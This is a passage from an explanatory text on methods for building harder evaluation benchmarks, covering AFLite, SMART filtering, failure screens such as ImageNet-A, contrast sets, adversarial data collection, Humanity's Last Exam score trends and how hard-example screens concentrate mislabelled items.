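Stronger embeddings made the test harder for every model, but even the weakest lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points. A small part of the drop came from having less training data, because the models also trained on the filtered data. The strictest filter left 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples. When trained on 92,000 random examples, RoBERTa scored 88.3%, so the smaller training set probably accounts for about 4 of the 30 points it lost.

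Human accuracy also fell, by 10 points. AFLite removes examples that are simply easy along with those that contain shortcuts, because a classifier predicts both correctly. A larger share of the examples it keeps may also have doubtful labels, which a later section discusses.

AFLite also works on images. When Le Bras and colleagues used it to filter ImageNet down to 40% of its examples, the accuracy of their best network, EfficientNet-B7, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. The same network scored 78.8% on the ordinary test set when trained on a random 40% of the training data.

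#### Filtering only the evaluation data

In these experiments, AFLite filtered the training data as well as the test data. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted it to make the test harder without changing the data models learn from. Their version runs AFLite on the training set as usual. In each round, the same classifiers also predict the evaluation examples, and the algorithm removes every evaluation example whose score reaches the threshold.

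The classifiers are never trained on the evaluation examples, and any number of these examples can be removed in one round. In most cases, more than half were removed in the first round. Phang and colleagues repeated this filtering with 18 filter models, the models whose answers or embeddings are used to decide which examples stay in the test. With the strongest filter model, no tested model scored above 45% on MNLI, another inference benchmark, where guessing gets about 33%. Scores that close to guessing leave little room for differences between models. A later section covers how the choice of filter model affects the ranking of the tested models.

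### SMART filtering

Both versions of AFLite need thousands of training examples, which many benchmarks for large language models don't have. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) used the answers of existing models instead. They chose seven leading open models from different organisations, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, and applied three rules independently to multiple-choice questions.

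- A question is easy if all seven models answer it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. The filter removes these questions but keeps a random tenth of them, so that evaluators can notice if a future model starts failing them.
- A question is probably contaminated (present in the models' training data) if all seven choose the correct option with a confidence above 0.8 when they see only the options. The filter removes all of these.
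- Two questions are near-duplicates if their embeddings are closer than a threshold, which depends on how the distances in that dataset are distributed. The filter groups such questions into clusters and removes a random half of each cluster.

Before applying the rules, Gupta and colleagues deleted exact copies and any group of questions very different from the rest. In MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, they removed 895 questions about moral scenarios.

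The rule for contaminated questions probably also catches questions whose wrong options look implausible. A model may pick the right option without seeing the question because it has memorised the answer, or because it can rule out the other options, a shortcut like the ones in SNLI hypotheses. Neither kind of question tests what it should.

The table gives the results for three benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. A question can fall under more than one rule, so the percentages don't add up to the total reduction.

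| | ARC | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before filtering | 3,530 | 14,042 | 1,221 |
| Easy | 64.4% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| Answered without the question | 3.5% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Near-duplicates | 12.6% | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| Questions after filtering | 1,097 | 8,000 | 802 |
| Score of the best model, before and after | 93.9%, 83.0% | 84.1%, 74.3% | 88.5%, 84.5% |
| Kendall correlation between old and new rankings | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.965 |
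| Correlation with human preferences, before and after | 0.783, 0.845 | 0.764, 0.776 | 0.666, 0.660 |

The lower scores follow almost automatically from the first rule. Qwen2-72B, the best model on ARC, got about 215 of the original questions wrong and about 186 of the remaining ones, so it had failed only about 29 of the 2,433 questions that the filter removed. It was also one of the seven filter models, so by definition it had answered every "easy" question correctly.

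The rankings of 29 models hardly changed. A Kendall correlation of 0.951 means that, without ties, about 98% of model pairs stay in the same order. For only ranking models, the shorter tests work nearly as well and cost less to run.

The human preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. After filtering, agreement with its ratings rose clearly on ARC, rose slightly on MMLU, and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA. With 29 models, the two smaller changes probably don't mean much. Agreement on ARC could rise even though the ranking barely moved, because Gupta and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which also depends on the size of the gaps between models. Scores near the top of the original ARC are close together. Qwen2-72B led Yi-34B by 3.7 points before filtering and 10.6 after. The filter therefore probably improved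 the spacing of the models more than their order.

SMART filtering also changes a benchmark's balance of subjects. It removed 73% of MMLU's questions on high school government and politics, but only 4% of those on abstract algebra and 13% of those on professional law. Professional law's share of the test rose from 11% to 17%. An evaluator who wants to keep the original balance would have to reweight the subjects.

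### Failure screens

A failure screen is much stricter and keeps only the examples that one or more filter models get wrong. The best-known dataset built this way is ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019).

*Natural Adversarial Examples* built its ImageNet-A test set from 200 ImageNet categories that are different enough for any confusion to be a glaring mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. The photographs came from sites including iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had labelled them. Two versions of ResNet-50 each classified ten crops of every photograph. A photograph was kept only if both networks got every crop wrong and neither gave the correct category a probability above 15%.

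Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, because some common mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, would otherwise have dominated the test. Graduate students then picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the categories. Of 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, 8,925 passed the screen and 1,452 remained after the limit on confusions. The students chose 80 of these, though they could have found hundreds more with more time.

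The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of them right, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard photographs of the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The photographs were also hard for networks not used in the screen. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and DeiT-base, which has a very different design, scored 28%.

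Selecting examples that a model gets wrong doesn't show why they are hard. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A comes from how the photographs are framed. Enlarging each photograph and keeping only the centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. By then ImageNet-A was also no longer very hard for the best models. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on internet images and text, classified 71% of its images correctly.

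Taesiri and colleagues designed ImageNet-Hard to contain images that stay hard to classify however someone crops or resizes them. They resized each image to 36 sizes and cropped nine regions at each size, which gave 324 versions. They kept an image only if CLIP misclassified every version. The candidates came from ImageNet and six related datasets, including ImageNet-A and datasets of sketches and of photographs with artificial fog or snow.

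This left 13,925 images, many of which had no clear answer. One was entirely black but labeled "great white shark". The researchers removed 295 such images. One researcher then flagged 3,133 ambiguous images for 41 students to check, and the team removed another 2,280 as a result. They also dropped 370 images from categories that overlap, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The final set has 10,980 images. The checking took far more human work than the screen itself, and label errors still remained, as a later section explains.

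CLIP classifies 1.9% of ImageNet-Hard images correctly, mostly because of how the researchers selected the images. AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 7.3% right, even though it scores 56% on the ordinary ImageNet test and CLIP scores 75%. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model they tested, scores 39% on ImageNet-Hard and 88% on ImageNet.

### Disagreement between models

To compare models, an evaluator can select the questions on which they disagree. If μ is the share of models that answer a question correctly, the variance of their results is μ(1 − μ). This variance is highest when half the models answer correctly, and those questions also separate the most pairs of models.

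However, models can disagree because they are guessing. If every model guesses on a question with four options, about a quarter will be right, and the variance will be about 0.19, three quarters of the maximum. An ambiguous question can have the same effect. Evaluators should therefore also check that stronger models tend to do better on the question, which item response theory measures as discrimination. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues tried a filter based on difficulty and discrimination. It removed 28% to 31% of the questions in each benchmark but hardly changed agreement with human preferences.

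Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, combine difficulty and variance in a single score. Their benchmark covers 13 tasks in traditional Chinese medicine, and they scored each question by the results of 14 models:

D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ,

where μ is the models' average score on the question and σ is the variance. The 400 questions with the highest D in each task form LingLanMedBench-Hard. The best overall average fell from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on this subset.

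The variance term does less than it seems to. For a question that a model gets either right or wrong, σ equals μ(1 − μ), so

D = 1 − 0.5μ − 0.5μ².

This always falls as μ rises, so D ranks such questions in the same order as the failure rate does. The variance can affect the order only in tasks that give partial credit. A disputed question can outrank one that every model fails only if the weight on the variance is greater than 1. With a weight of 2, for example, questions that a quarter of the models get right score highest.

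LingLanMedBench-Hard therefore has the weaknesses of a test made of the hardest questions. One task is to choose the right treatment principle from five options, so guessing gets 20%. Qwen3-30B, the best model on the full set, fell from 80.4% to 23.8%. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest score on the full set, 68.2%, but the highest on the hard subset, 33.5%. Its lead probably comes from how the questions were selected rather than from greater skill at difficult cases. Half of the 14 models belong to the Qwen3 family, so questions that those models tend to get wrong were more likely to enter the subset, which favors a model that makes different mistakes.

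### Selecting mostly from the middle

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *ILDAE*, looked for a small subset of a dataset that would rank models in the same order as the full dataset. They chose mostly examples of medium difficulty, since very easy and very hard ones separate few models. They also included a few very easy and very hard examples to help distinguish among very weak models and among very strong ones.

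They measured difficulty with 120 versions of RoBERTa, trained on different amounts of data or with different shares of deliberately wrong labels, and saved after each of ten passes through the data. An example's difficulty was 1 minus the average probability that these versions assigned to the correct answer. They then compared the rankings of 27 other models on the selected examples and on the full dataset.

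With 5% of the examples, the Kendall correlation between the ranking of models on those examples and their ranking on the full dataset averaged 0.58 across 23 datasets, which means that about 79% of pairs were in the same order. The correlation was highest on MNLI, at 0.93 (about 96% of pairs), and only 0.03 on WinoGrande. Even with 20% of the examples, the average was 0.72. Varshney and colleagues point out that many models scored close to chance on datasets such as WinoGrande, so the ranking on the full dataset was largely noise and no selection could have reproduced it reliably.

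Choosing by difficulty worked better than choosing at random. With 1% of the examples, the average correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.31 for random selection. So a small selection can replace a full test when the models differ clearly, but an evaluator should first check this on models that have been scored on both.

Another aim is to reproduce the full score rather than the ranking. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents EssenceBench, which first removes questions that have similar text or that the same models get right. A genetic algorithm then starts with random subsets and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones until a statistical model can accurately predict the full score from one of them. With 100 questions from MMLU, the typical error was 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for a random subset. Subsets chosen by perplexity or gradient size, both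 related to difficulty, had errors of about 10 points, so examples that stand out by such measures can be a very poor guide to the overall score.

### Why the hardest examples make a poor test

Choosing the extremes can fail, as it did in a study of malware detection. Commercial detectors run on hundreds of millions of computers, so an improvement of 0.1 percentage points matters, but academic datasets are usually too small to show it. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to build harder benchmarks on which detectors would differ more.

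Malware comes in families of related programs. Patel and colleagues had 184 families with 10,000 files each. They trained a separate detector on each family, plus an equal number of harmless files, and measured what share of every family each detector recognised. This gave a 184 × 184 table of results.

Training on the families from which a detector generalises worst may make a benchmark too hard to show which detector is better. Patel and colleagues trained a detector on the ten worst families and tested it on the others. It recognised nearly every file from the ten training families and almost none from the rest. The training families were so distinctive that the detector had learned to recognise each one individually and to treat everything else as harmless. If other detectors fail in the same way, they will all score close to zero.

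Choosing the families that generalise best didn't work well either. A detector trained on the best five families recognised 70% of malware on average, but it caught nearly all of some families and almost none of others. The families at either extreme add little to a comparison between detectors.

Patel and colleagues solved this by setting a target recognition rate of 90% for an easy benchmark, 50% for a medium one and 25% for a hard one. Their algorithm randomly picks a training family and a test family from the pairs whose recognition rate is within five percentage points of the target. It keeps the pair only if each new family is also within that range when paired with every family of the other kind chosen so far. It continues until it has ten families of each kind, and widens the range if it gets stuck.

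The differences between detectors were larger on the hard split. XGBoost, which uses expert-designed features, led a simpler method based on short byte sequences by 4.8 points on an ordinary split and by 14.3 points on the hard one. MalConv, the network that supplied the table of results, fell from 91% to 45%, and an extended version of it fell from 93% to 33%. Patel and colleagues describe these figures as accuracy, but half of the test files are harmless, so a detector could get 50% by calling every file harmless. The lower figures may instead be the share of malware that each detector found.

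Questions that every model fails may have wrong official answers. Gupta and colleagues looked at the MMLU questions that all seven of their models got wrong with a confidence above 0.8, about 1.4% of the total. The official answer was wrong for slightly more than half of them. A test made up of the hardest MMLU questions would therefore include many on which a model loses points for answering correctly.

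### What each method needs and selects for

The table includes the support vectors that Li and colleagues used to find hard trials in speaker verification.

| Method | What it needs | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|
| AFLite | Embeddings and thousands of labelled examples to train classifiers | Answers that simple classifiers can't predict |
| AFLite for evaluation data | The same, with a separate training set | The same, without changing the training data |
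| SMART filtering | Answers and confidence from several strong models, and embeddings | A shorter test without easy, contaminated or repeated questions |
| Failure screen | One or more filter models, a very large pool, and people to check the results | The errors of the filter models |
| Support vectors | Scores from several systems for every example | Examples near the boundary between classes or on the wrong side of it |
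| Disagreement | Right and wrong answers from many models | Questions that separate the most pairs of models |
| Mostly medium difficulty | A difficulty score for every example | The same ranking as the full test |
| EssenceBench | Answers from many models to every question | The same score as the full test |
| Target recognition rate | Examples in known groups, and a model trained on each group | A chosen level of difficulty |

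A company that wants to test new models every week at low cost could use SMART filtering or select mostly medium-difficulty examples. A failure screen suits researchers who want to study a model's mistakes, but its scores are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

All of these methods need correct answers for the pool, and none can select a kind of example the pool doesn't contain, such as parcels near 20 kg if the depot's records have none.

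## Writing and finding new hard examples

If the depot's records contain no parcels near 20 kg, the staff can pack some. Similarly, when a pool has too few hard examples, benchmark designers can edit existing examples, ask people to write new ones that a current model gets wrong, or search the web for difficult material.

### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a test example together with slightly edited versions, most of which have a different correct answer. At the depot, someone could remove 5 kg from a 23 kg parcel and reseal the box. The correct mark changes from "heavy" to "light", but the box stays the same size, so the camera from the first section will get one of the two versions wrong.

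Gardner and colleagues give an example from NLVR2, a benchmark in which a model sees two images and a sentence and has to decide whether the sentence is true. The original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, face to face in one of the images. Changing "two" to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes it false. Replacing one of the images instead can also make it false. A model that had only learned to look for dogs facing each other would get the original right and the versions with three dogs or different colours wrong.

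Small edits work because they keep most of the original wording, including any shortcut in it, while changing the answer. Questions in DROP, a reading benchmark that requires counting and arithmetic, often ask which of two events happened first, and the order of events in the passage usually reveals the answer. Gardner and colleagues swapped the order or the dates, and added a reasoning step to other questions. MTMSN, a leading model for this task, had an F1 score of 79.9 on the original test, 67.5 on questions with an extra step and 47.3 on questions with reordered events.

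To score a model on contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues use consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. For N sets,

consistency = (1/N) · Σ (1 if every answer in set k is correct, otherwise 0).

If every set contains an edit that changes the answer, a model that ignores the edits scores zero, however well it does on the originals.

They made contrast sets for ten language datasets and tested each with a model that was among the best in 2020. Every model did worse on the edited examples than on the original test, by 4.6 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows the five datasets with exactly one edit per original. The last column is the product of the two accuracies, which is the consistency we would expect if a model's mistakes on the original and edited versions were independent.

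| Dataset | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency | Expected if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |
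| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% |

Consistency is far below the expected value only for UD English. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser usually chose the same word both times, so it got one sentence right and the other wrong. On the other four datasets, consistency is about as low as expected from the accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) makes this kind of comparison and finds that the MC-TACO model, despite its 8.0% consistency, is more consistent than an equally accurate model would be in 95.2% of cases. Consistency figures are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy. They also tend to fall as the number of edits per set rises, because the model has more chances to make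 a mistake.

The edited examples could be harder or less clear than the originals. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering at least 100 pairs from each themselves, and nobody answered examples they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref, a test of what pronouns and names refer to. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, so greater difficulty might explain nearly half of that drop, but much less of the drops on the other three datasets.

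Contrast sets are fairly quick to write. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples, although sentence-structure examples took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to write its contrast sets, because the creators know best what the dataset should test. A contrast set can reveal errors in a model's decision boundary near an example, but it can't prove the boundary is correct there, because nobody can write every possible edit.

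#### Later models

The drops in the table are from 2020, and models have improved a lot since then. In a related test, a model chooses between a correct translation and a plausible wrong one, where the correct pronoun depends on an earlier sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got 97% right when it reasoned before answering, compared with 64% in a 2022 study. But pairs of similar examples can still be very hard. The vulnerable functions and their repaired versions described earlier are also contrast sets, and even recent models rarely got both functions in a pair right.

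Language models can also write the edits. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues expected this to be difficult, since changing the correct answer on purpose usually requires a model that can already do the task. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) tried several models as writers. Edits by most of them lowered classifiers' accuracy about as much as contrast sets written by people. But the classifiers often did better on edits by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original examples, possibly because these models rewrote the text so clearly that it moved far from the boundary between labels. Anyone who generates contrast sets automatically should therefore check that they are at least as hard as the originals.

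### Writing examples to fool a model

Gardner and colleagues advise against showing writers a model's answers while they work, because the writers may start to aim at that model's quirks. Other researchers show writers the answers deliberately. An influential example is ANLI, the benchmark in *Adversarial NLI*.

1. A paid writer receives a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
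2. A model predicts the label, and the writer immediately sees its prediction.
3. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round of the project and ten in later rounds.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check whether the writer's label is correct.
5. After each round, the researchers train a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and the writers try to fool that one.

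Writers received a bonus for each example that fooled the model and passed the check. Without the check, they could have earned bonuses by writing hypotheses that didn't fit the label, since the model's correct answer would then have counted as wrong.

Bartolo and colleagues (2020) used a similar method for reading comprehension in *Beat the AI*. Writers asked questions about a passage and marked the answers, trying to find questions that a model answered wrongly. The dataset, AdversarialQA, has 36,000 questions, a third written against each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, in increasing order of strength. In *Dynabench*, Kiela and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public platform for several tasks, where new rounds could begin whenever models improved.

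#### Does fooling a model measure the task?

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that tests built this way are hard for current models but not necessarily good measures of the ability in question. A set of examples that fool a model may leave out whole parts of the task that the model already does well. They also argue that the method doesn't address the underlying problems with benchmarks, such as unreliable labels and test sets too small to detect improvements.

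Poor coverage can change which model scores higher on a test. Suppose half of a task involves negation and half involves arithmetic, and the model in the loop has mastered negation. Every question that fools it will be about arithmetic, so a test built from those questions will have none about negation. Suppose also that a new model, C, gets 95% of negation questions and 50% of arithmetic questions right, while another, D, gets 60% of both. C would beat D by 72.5% to 60% on a balanced test, but D would win by 60% to 50% on the new test, and the results would not show that D has trouble with negation.

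Kiela and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks are also misleading. Models were reaching human scores on them within a year or two, yet people could still easily find simple examples that those models got wrong. Repeated rounds with several different models should make the examples depend less on any one model's quirks. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for models that don't exist yet. They assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable substitute, but say they have no guarantee of this.

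AdversarialQA provides some evidence for their side. Bartolo and colleagues collected questions that RoBERTa couldn't answer after ordinary training. RoBERTa's F1 score on these questions was 39.9 after it was trained on questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, and 41.0 after it was trained on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. Since the questions written against BiDAF helped almost as much, they can't have depended only on BiDAF's particular weaknesses. But this result is about training data and doesn't rebut Bowman and Dahl's point about coverage, because a set of questions can be hard for every model and still test only arithmetic.

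The two sides disagree partly because they want tests for different purposes. Collecting a model's failures makes sense for finding its weaknesses, but measuring how well it does the whole task also requires examples it gets right, in realistic proportions. Writing examples to make a particular model fail also puts that model at a disadvantage in later comparisons (covered below).

### Humanity's Last Exam

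The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created after models began scoring over 90% on MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew are closed, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*.

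Writers had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. Questions without an image were also tried on o1-mini and o1-preview. If a question required an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these requirements.

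Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then gave feedback on these questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the best. This left 2,700 public questions and a private set. After the release, the organisers removed questions in which readers had reported errors and questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. They replaced some of these with questions from a reserve, which brought the final total to 2,500. The writers of the 50 best questions received $5,000 each, and the writers of the next 500 received $500 each. Anyone who wrote an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

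In early 2025, o1 had the highest score on the full set, 8.0%. A newer model, o3-mini, got 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that scores were low partly by design, since o1 had already failed almost all of these questions. It still scored above zero because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and because it had already answered some of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

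Models that weren't used to select the questions also did badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6%, within the range of the models that were used. At least for models of about the same age, this supports the assumption behind Dynabench that questions several good models get wrong tend to be hard for others too.

#### From 8% to 74%

The assumption held up much less well over time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. In less than two years, the questions went from nearly impossible for the best models to mostly solved.

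Part of the increase comes from the tools, which o1 didn't have. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that summarises Anthropic's tests of the model. The tools included web search and code execution, and Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. If tools help Claude Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, they account for about an eighth of the rise from 8% to 74.2%.

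Scores also depend on who does the testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 got 53% in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the highest score recorded until then, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, where every model gets the same questions and instructions, apparently without tools, the best score is 54.8%. The leaderboard score is a fairer comparison with the original 8%, and it is still far higher.

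Some of the increase could come from training on the questions, which have been public since early 2025. The private questions could help settle this, but Scale Labs doesn't publish models' scores on them.

The exam is no longer nearly impossible, but it still works as a test and may be more useful for comparing models than when it was new. A question that a model gets right half the time provides about 3.4 times as much information about its ability as one it gets right 8% of the time, by the formula P(1 − P) from an earlier section. Phan and colleagues warned that small differences between scores near zero meant little. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, the top model is now more than eight points ahead of the second, and the fifth has 44.5%. These scores give a value of 0.34 on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, who count 0.7 or more as high saturation. Scores may have less room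 to rise than they appear to, however, because some of the exam's official answers are wrong, as a later section explains.

Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly score above 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. They also planned HLE-Rolling, a version that would change over time, and in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. This keeps the test difficult, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

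### Searching the web for hard texts

Experts are expensive, and they can't always tell what a model will find difficult. For example, a model may handle baroque music theory well, although it sounds hard, but struggle with texts about concrete masonry because of their specialised vocabulary. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, presents an automatic search for topics that current models find hard, and tests it mainly on machine translation.

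A language model builds a tree of topics by dividing broad categories, such as business and law, into five narrower topics each, then dividing those again until there are about 3,200 specific ones. To get an example for a topic, a language model searches Google and extracts a passage of 20 to 40 words. Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translate the passage from English into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rates every translation, including its own, from 0 to 100. The difficulty of the passage is 100 minus the average rating.

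Testing 25 passages for every topic would take a lot of compute, so the search uses a rule called ε-greedy to choose which topics to test more.

1. With probability ε, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.7, choose a random topic that hasn't come up before.
2. Otherwise, choose the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, unless it has reached a fixed limit on passages.
3. Find a passage on the chosen topic, measure its difficulty and update the topic's average.
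4. When the budget runs out, return the topics with the highest averages.

For example, suppose the first passage about leases has a difficulty of 40, the highest so far. The search then takes another passage about leases whenever it isn't trying a new topic. If the second passage has a difficulty of 10, the average for leases drops to 25, and another topic may now have the highest average. A topic therefore stays at the top only if its passages continue to be hard.

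Without this second look, the search would mostly find topics that seem hard by chance. After 6,000 passages from random topics, the ten topics that looked hardest had an estimated average difficulty of 35.8, but their actual difficulty, measured on more passages, was only 16.6. Most of them ranked high because of one or two unusually hard passages. With ε-greedy, the estimated and actual difficulty were both 24.0, close to the 24.6 of the ten truly hardest topics. The search came very close to this level after about 4,500 passages, or 6% of the number needed to test every topic fully. Xu and colleagues put the cost of a search with 20,000 requests at $104.

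#### How hard the texts are

The hardest topic, the difference between a prison and a jail, had a difficulty of 39.5. The next four were also about law, including leasehold estates and victim impact statements. By comparison, the hardest category in the 2025 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, had a difficulty of 17.3, even though its texts were several times as long and longer texts tend to be harder.

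That comparison favours the new method, because it sets the hardest of some 3,000 narrow topics against the average of a broad category such as speech or news. The hardest narrow topic within WMT's news texts might also be much harder than their average. The search finds difficult texts, but the result doesn't show that the web as a whole is harder than the existing benchmarks.

Most of the difficulty seems to be shared across systems. The ten hardest topics for Gemini had an average difficulty rank of 10 for Google Translate and 31 for Gemma. Difficulty varied more between target languages. The ten hardest topics for German had an average rank of 345 for Chinese, which is still in roughly the hardest ninth of all topics.

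A more serious risk is that the search finds texts on which the rating is wrong instead of the translation. Xu and colleagues checked this with MetricX, a separate program for rating translations. When they guided the search by Gemini's ratings, difficulty also increased according to MetricX. But when they guided it by MetricX, difficulty after 10,000 passages had risen to 19.9 according to MetricX and fallen from 8.0 to 5.6 according to Gemini. The search had apparently found texts whose translations get low ratings from MetricX even when they are good. Guiding the search by the average of both ratings increased difficulty on both, so it is safer to use two different kinds of rating, or to keep one aside as a check.

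#### Whether hard texts rank models better

Xu and colleagues also compared their difficult texts with a random selection of the same material. The difficult texts showed larger differences between models ranked next to each other, gave stronger statistical evidence for those differences, and produced a ranking closer to that of the full set. Choosing the texts on which the models' scores varied most was less reliable.

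In the previous section, the hardest examples often made a poor test. They probably work better here because each translation is rated from 0 to 100. Even on the ten hardest topics, the average rating was about 76, which left models room to differ in both directions. Models can't differ on questions that all of them get wrong. The evidence is limited, because Xu and colleagues present these results only as a graph and their main experiments involve just three translation systems, which allow only six possible rankings.

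When applied to factual questions, the same search found the hardest topics after exploring about 10% of the possibilities. An additional weakness here is that a language model writes both the question and its official answer from web search results, and nobody checks the answers. If the language model misreads a web page and writes a wrong answer, models that know the right one will appear to fail, and the search will return to that topic for more questions.

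## Why hard sets collect wrong labels

Any set built from the examples that models get wrong can also collect wrong labels. If the official label is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as failing, and the example enters the hard set along with the difficult ones.

Suppose the depot has 10,000 parcels of 23 kg, and a clerk has mistakenly recorded 100 of them as light. The original scale marks a 23 kg parcel correctly 99.87% of the time, so its marks differ from the records for about 13 of the 9,900 correctly recorded parcels and nearly all of the 100 mistakes. Someone who keeps only the parcels the scale appears to get wrong ends up with about 113, of which 88% are mislabelled, even though 99% of the original records were right. If they keep only parcels the scale appears to get wrong in two weighings, almost all of the 13 drop out and almost all of the mistakes stay.

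If the parcels weighed 20.2 kg, the scale would fail on about 4,165 correctly recorded parcels and only 58 wrongly recorded ones, so 1.4% of the failures would be mislabelled. Label errors are therefore most likely to make up most of what a failure screen selects when the filter models are very good at the task.

### From 11% to 61% on ImageNet

A short formula gives the share of wrong labels among the survivors, the examples that a screen keeps. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes it as

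θ = πc / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, c is the share of wrongly labelled examples that survive, and f is the share of all examples that survive. The product πc is the share of the pool that is both mislabelled and kept. A screen raises the error rate whenever c is larger than f.

Guo measured these quantities on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using 103 public classifiers as filter models. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong left 3.8% of the pool. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of the full pool and 61% of the images kept. The share of mislabelled images that passed the filter, c, was therefore 0.61 × 3.8 / 11.1, or about 21%, compared with 1.6% of correctly labelled images.

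These figures depend on knowing which labels are wrong, and people have relabelled the whole set twice. For ReImageNet (2026), annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts a label as wrong if its class, or an equivalent one, is not among the boxed objects. For ReaL (2020), people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. ReaL finds more wrong labels, 15.7% of the total. Both projects reject only 3,008 of the 9,858 labels that at least one rejects, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the effect appears with either set of judgements. According to ReaL, 69% of the images that pass the strictest screen have a wrong label.

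A further 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have failed by naming a different one. Only 11%, or 204 images, show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers recognised.

Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the official label, a common way to find label errors. Among the same number of lowest-ranked images, 58% had a wrong label. A strict failure screen therefore finds wrong labels about as well as a label-error detector, but the benchmark designer keeps the selected images in the test set.

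### How the error rate grows as a screen gets stricter

Guo tried 482 screens, varying how many classifiers had to fail and how many differently cropped views of an image each one saw. A screen with a single ResNet-50 kept nearly a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Except for screens that zoomed in on parts of an image, one curve fitted the results with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

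θ ≈ 1.3π / f^0.47.

With π at 11.1%, this gives 28% wrong labels when a quarter of the images are kept and 43% when a tenth are. Each time the number of images kept is halved, the share of wrong labels is multiplied by about 1.4.

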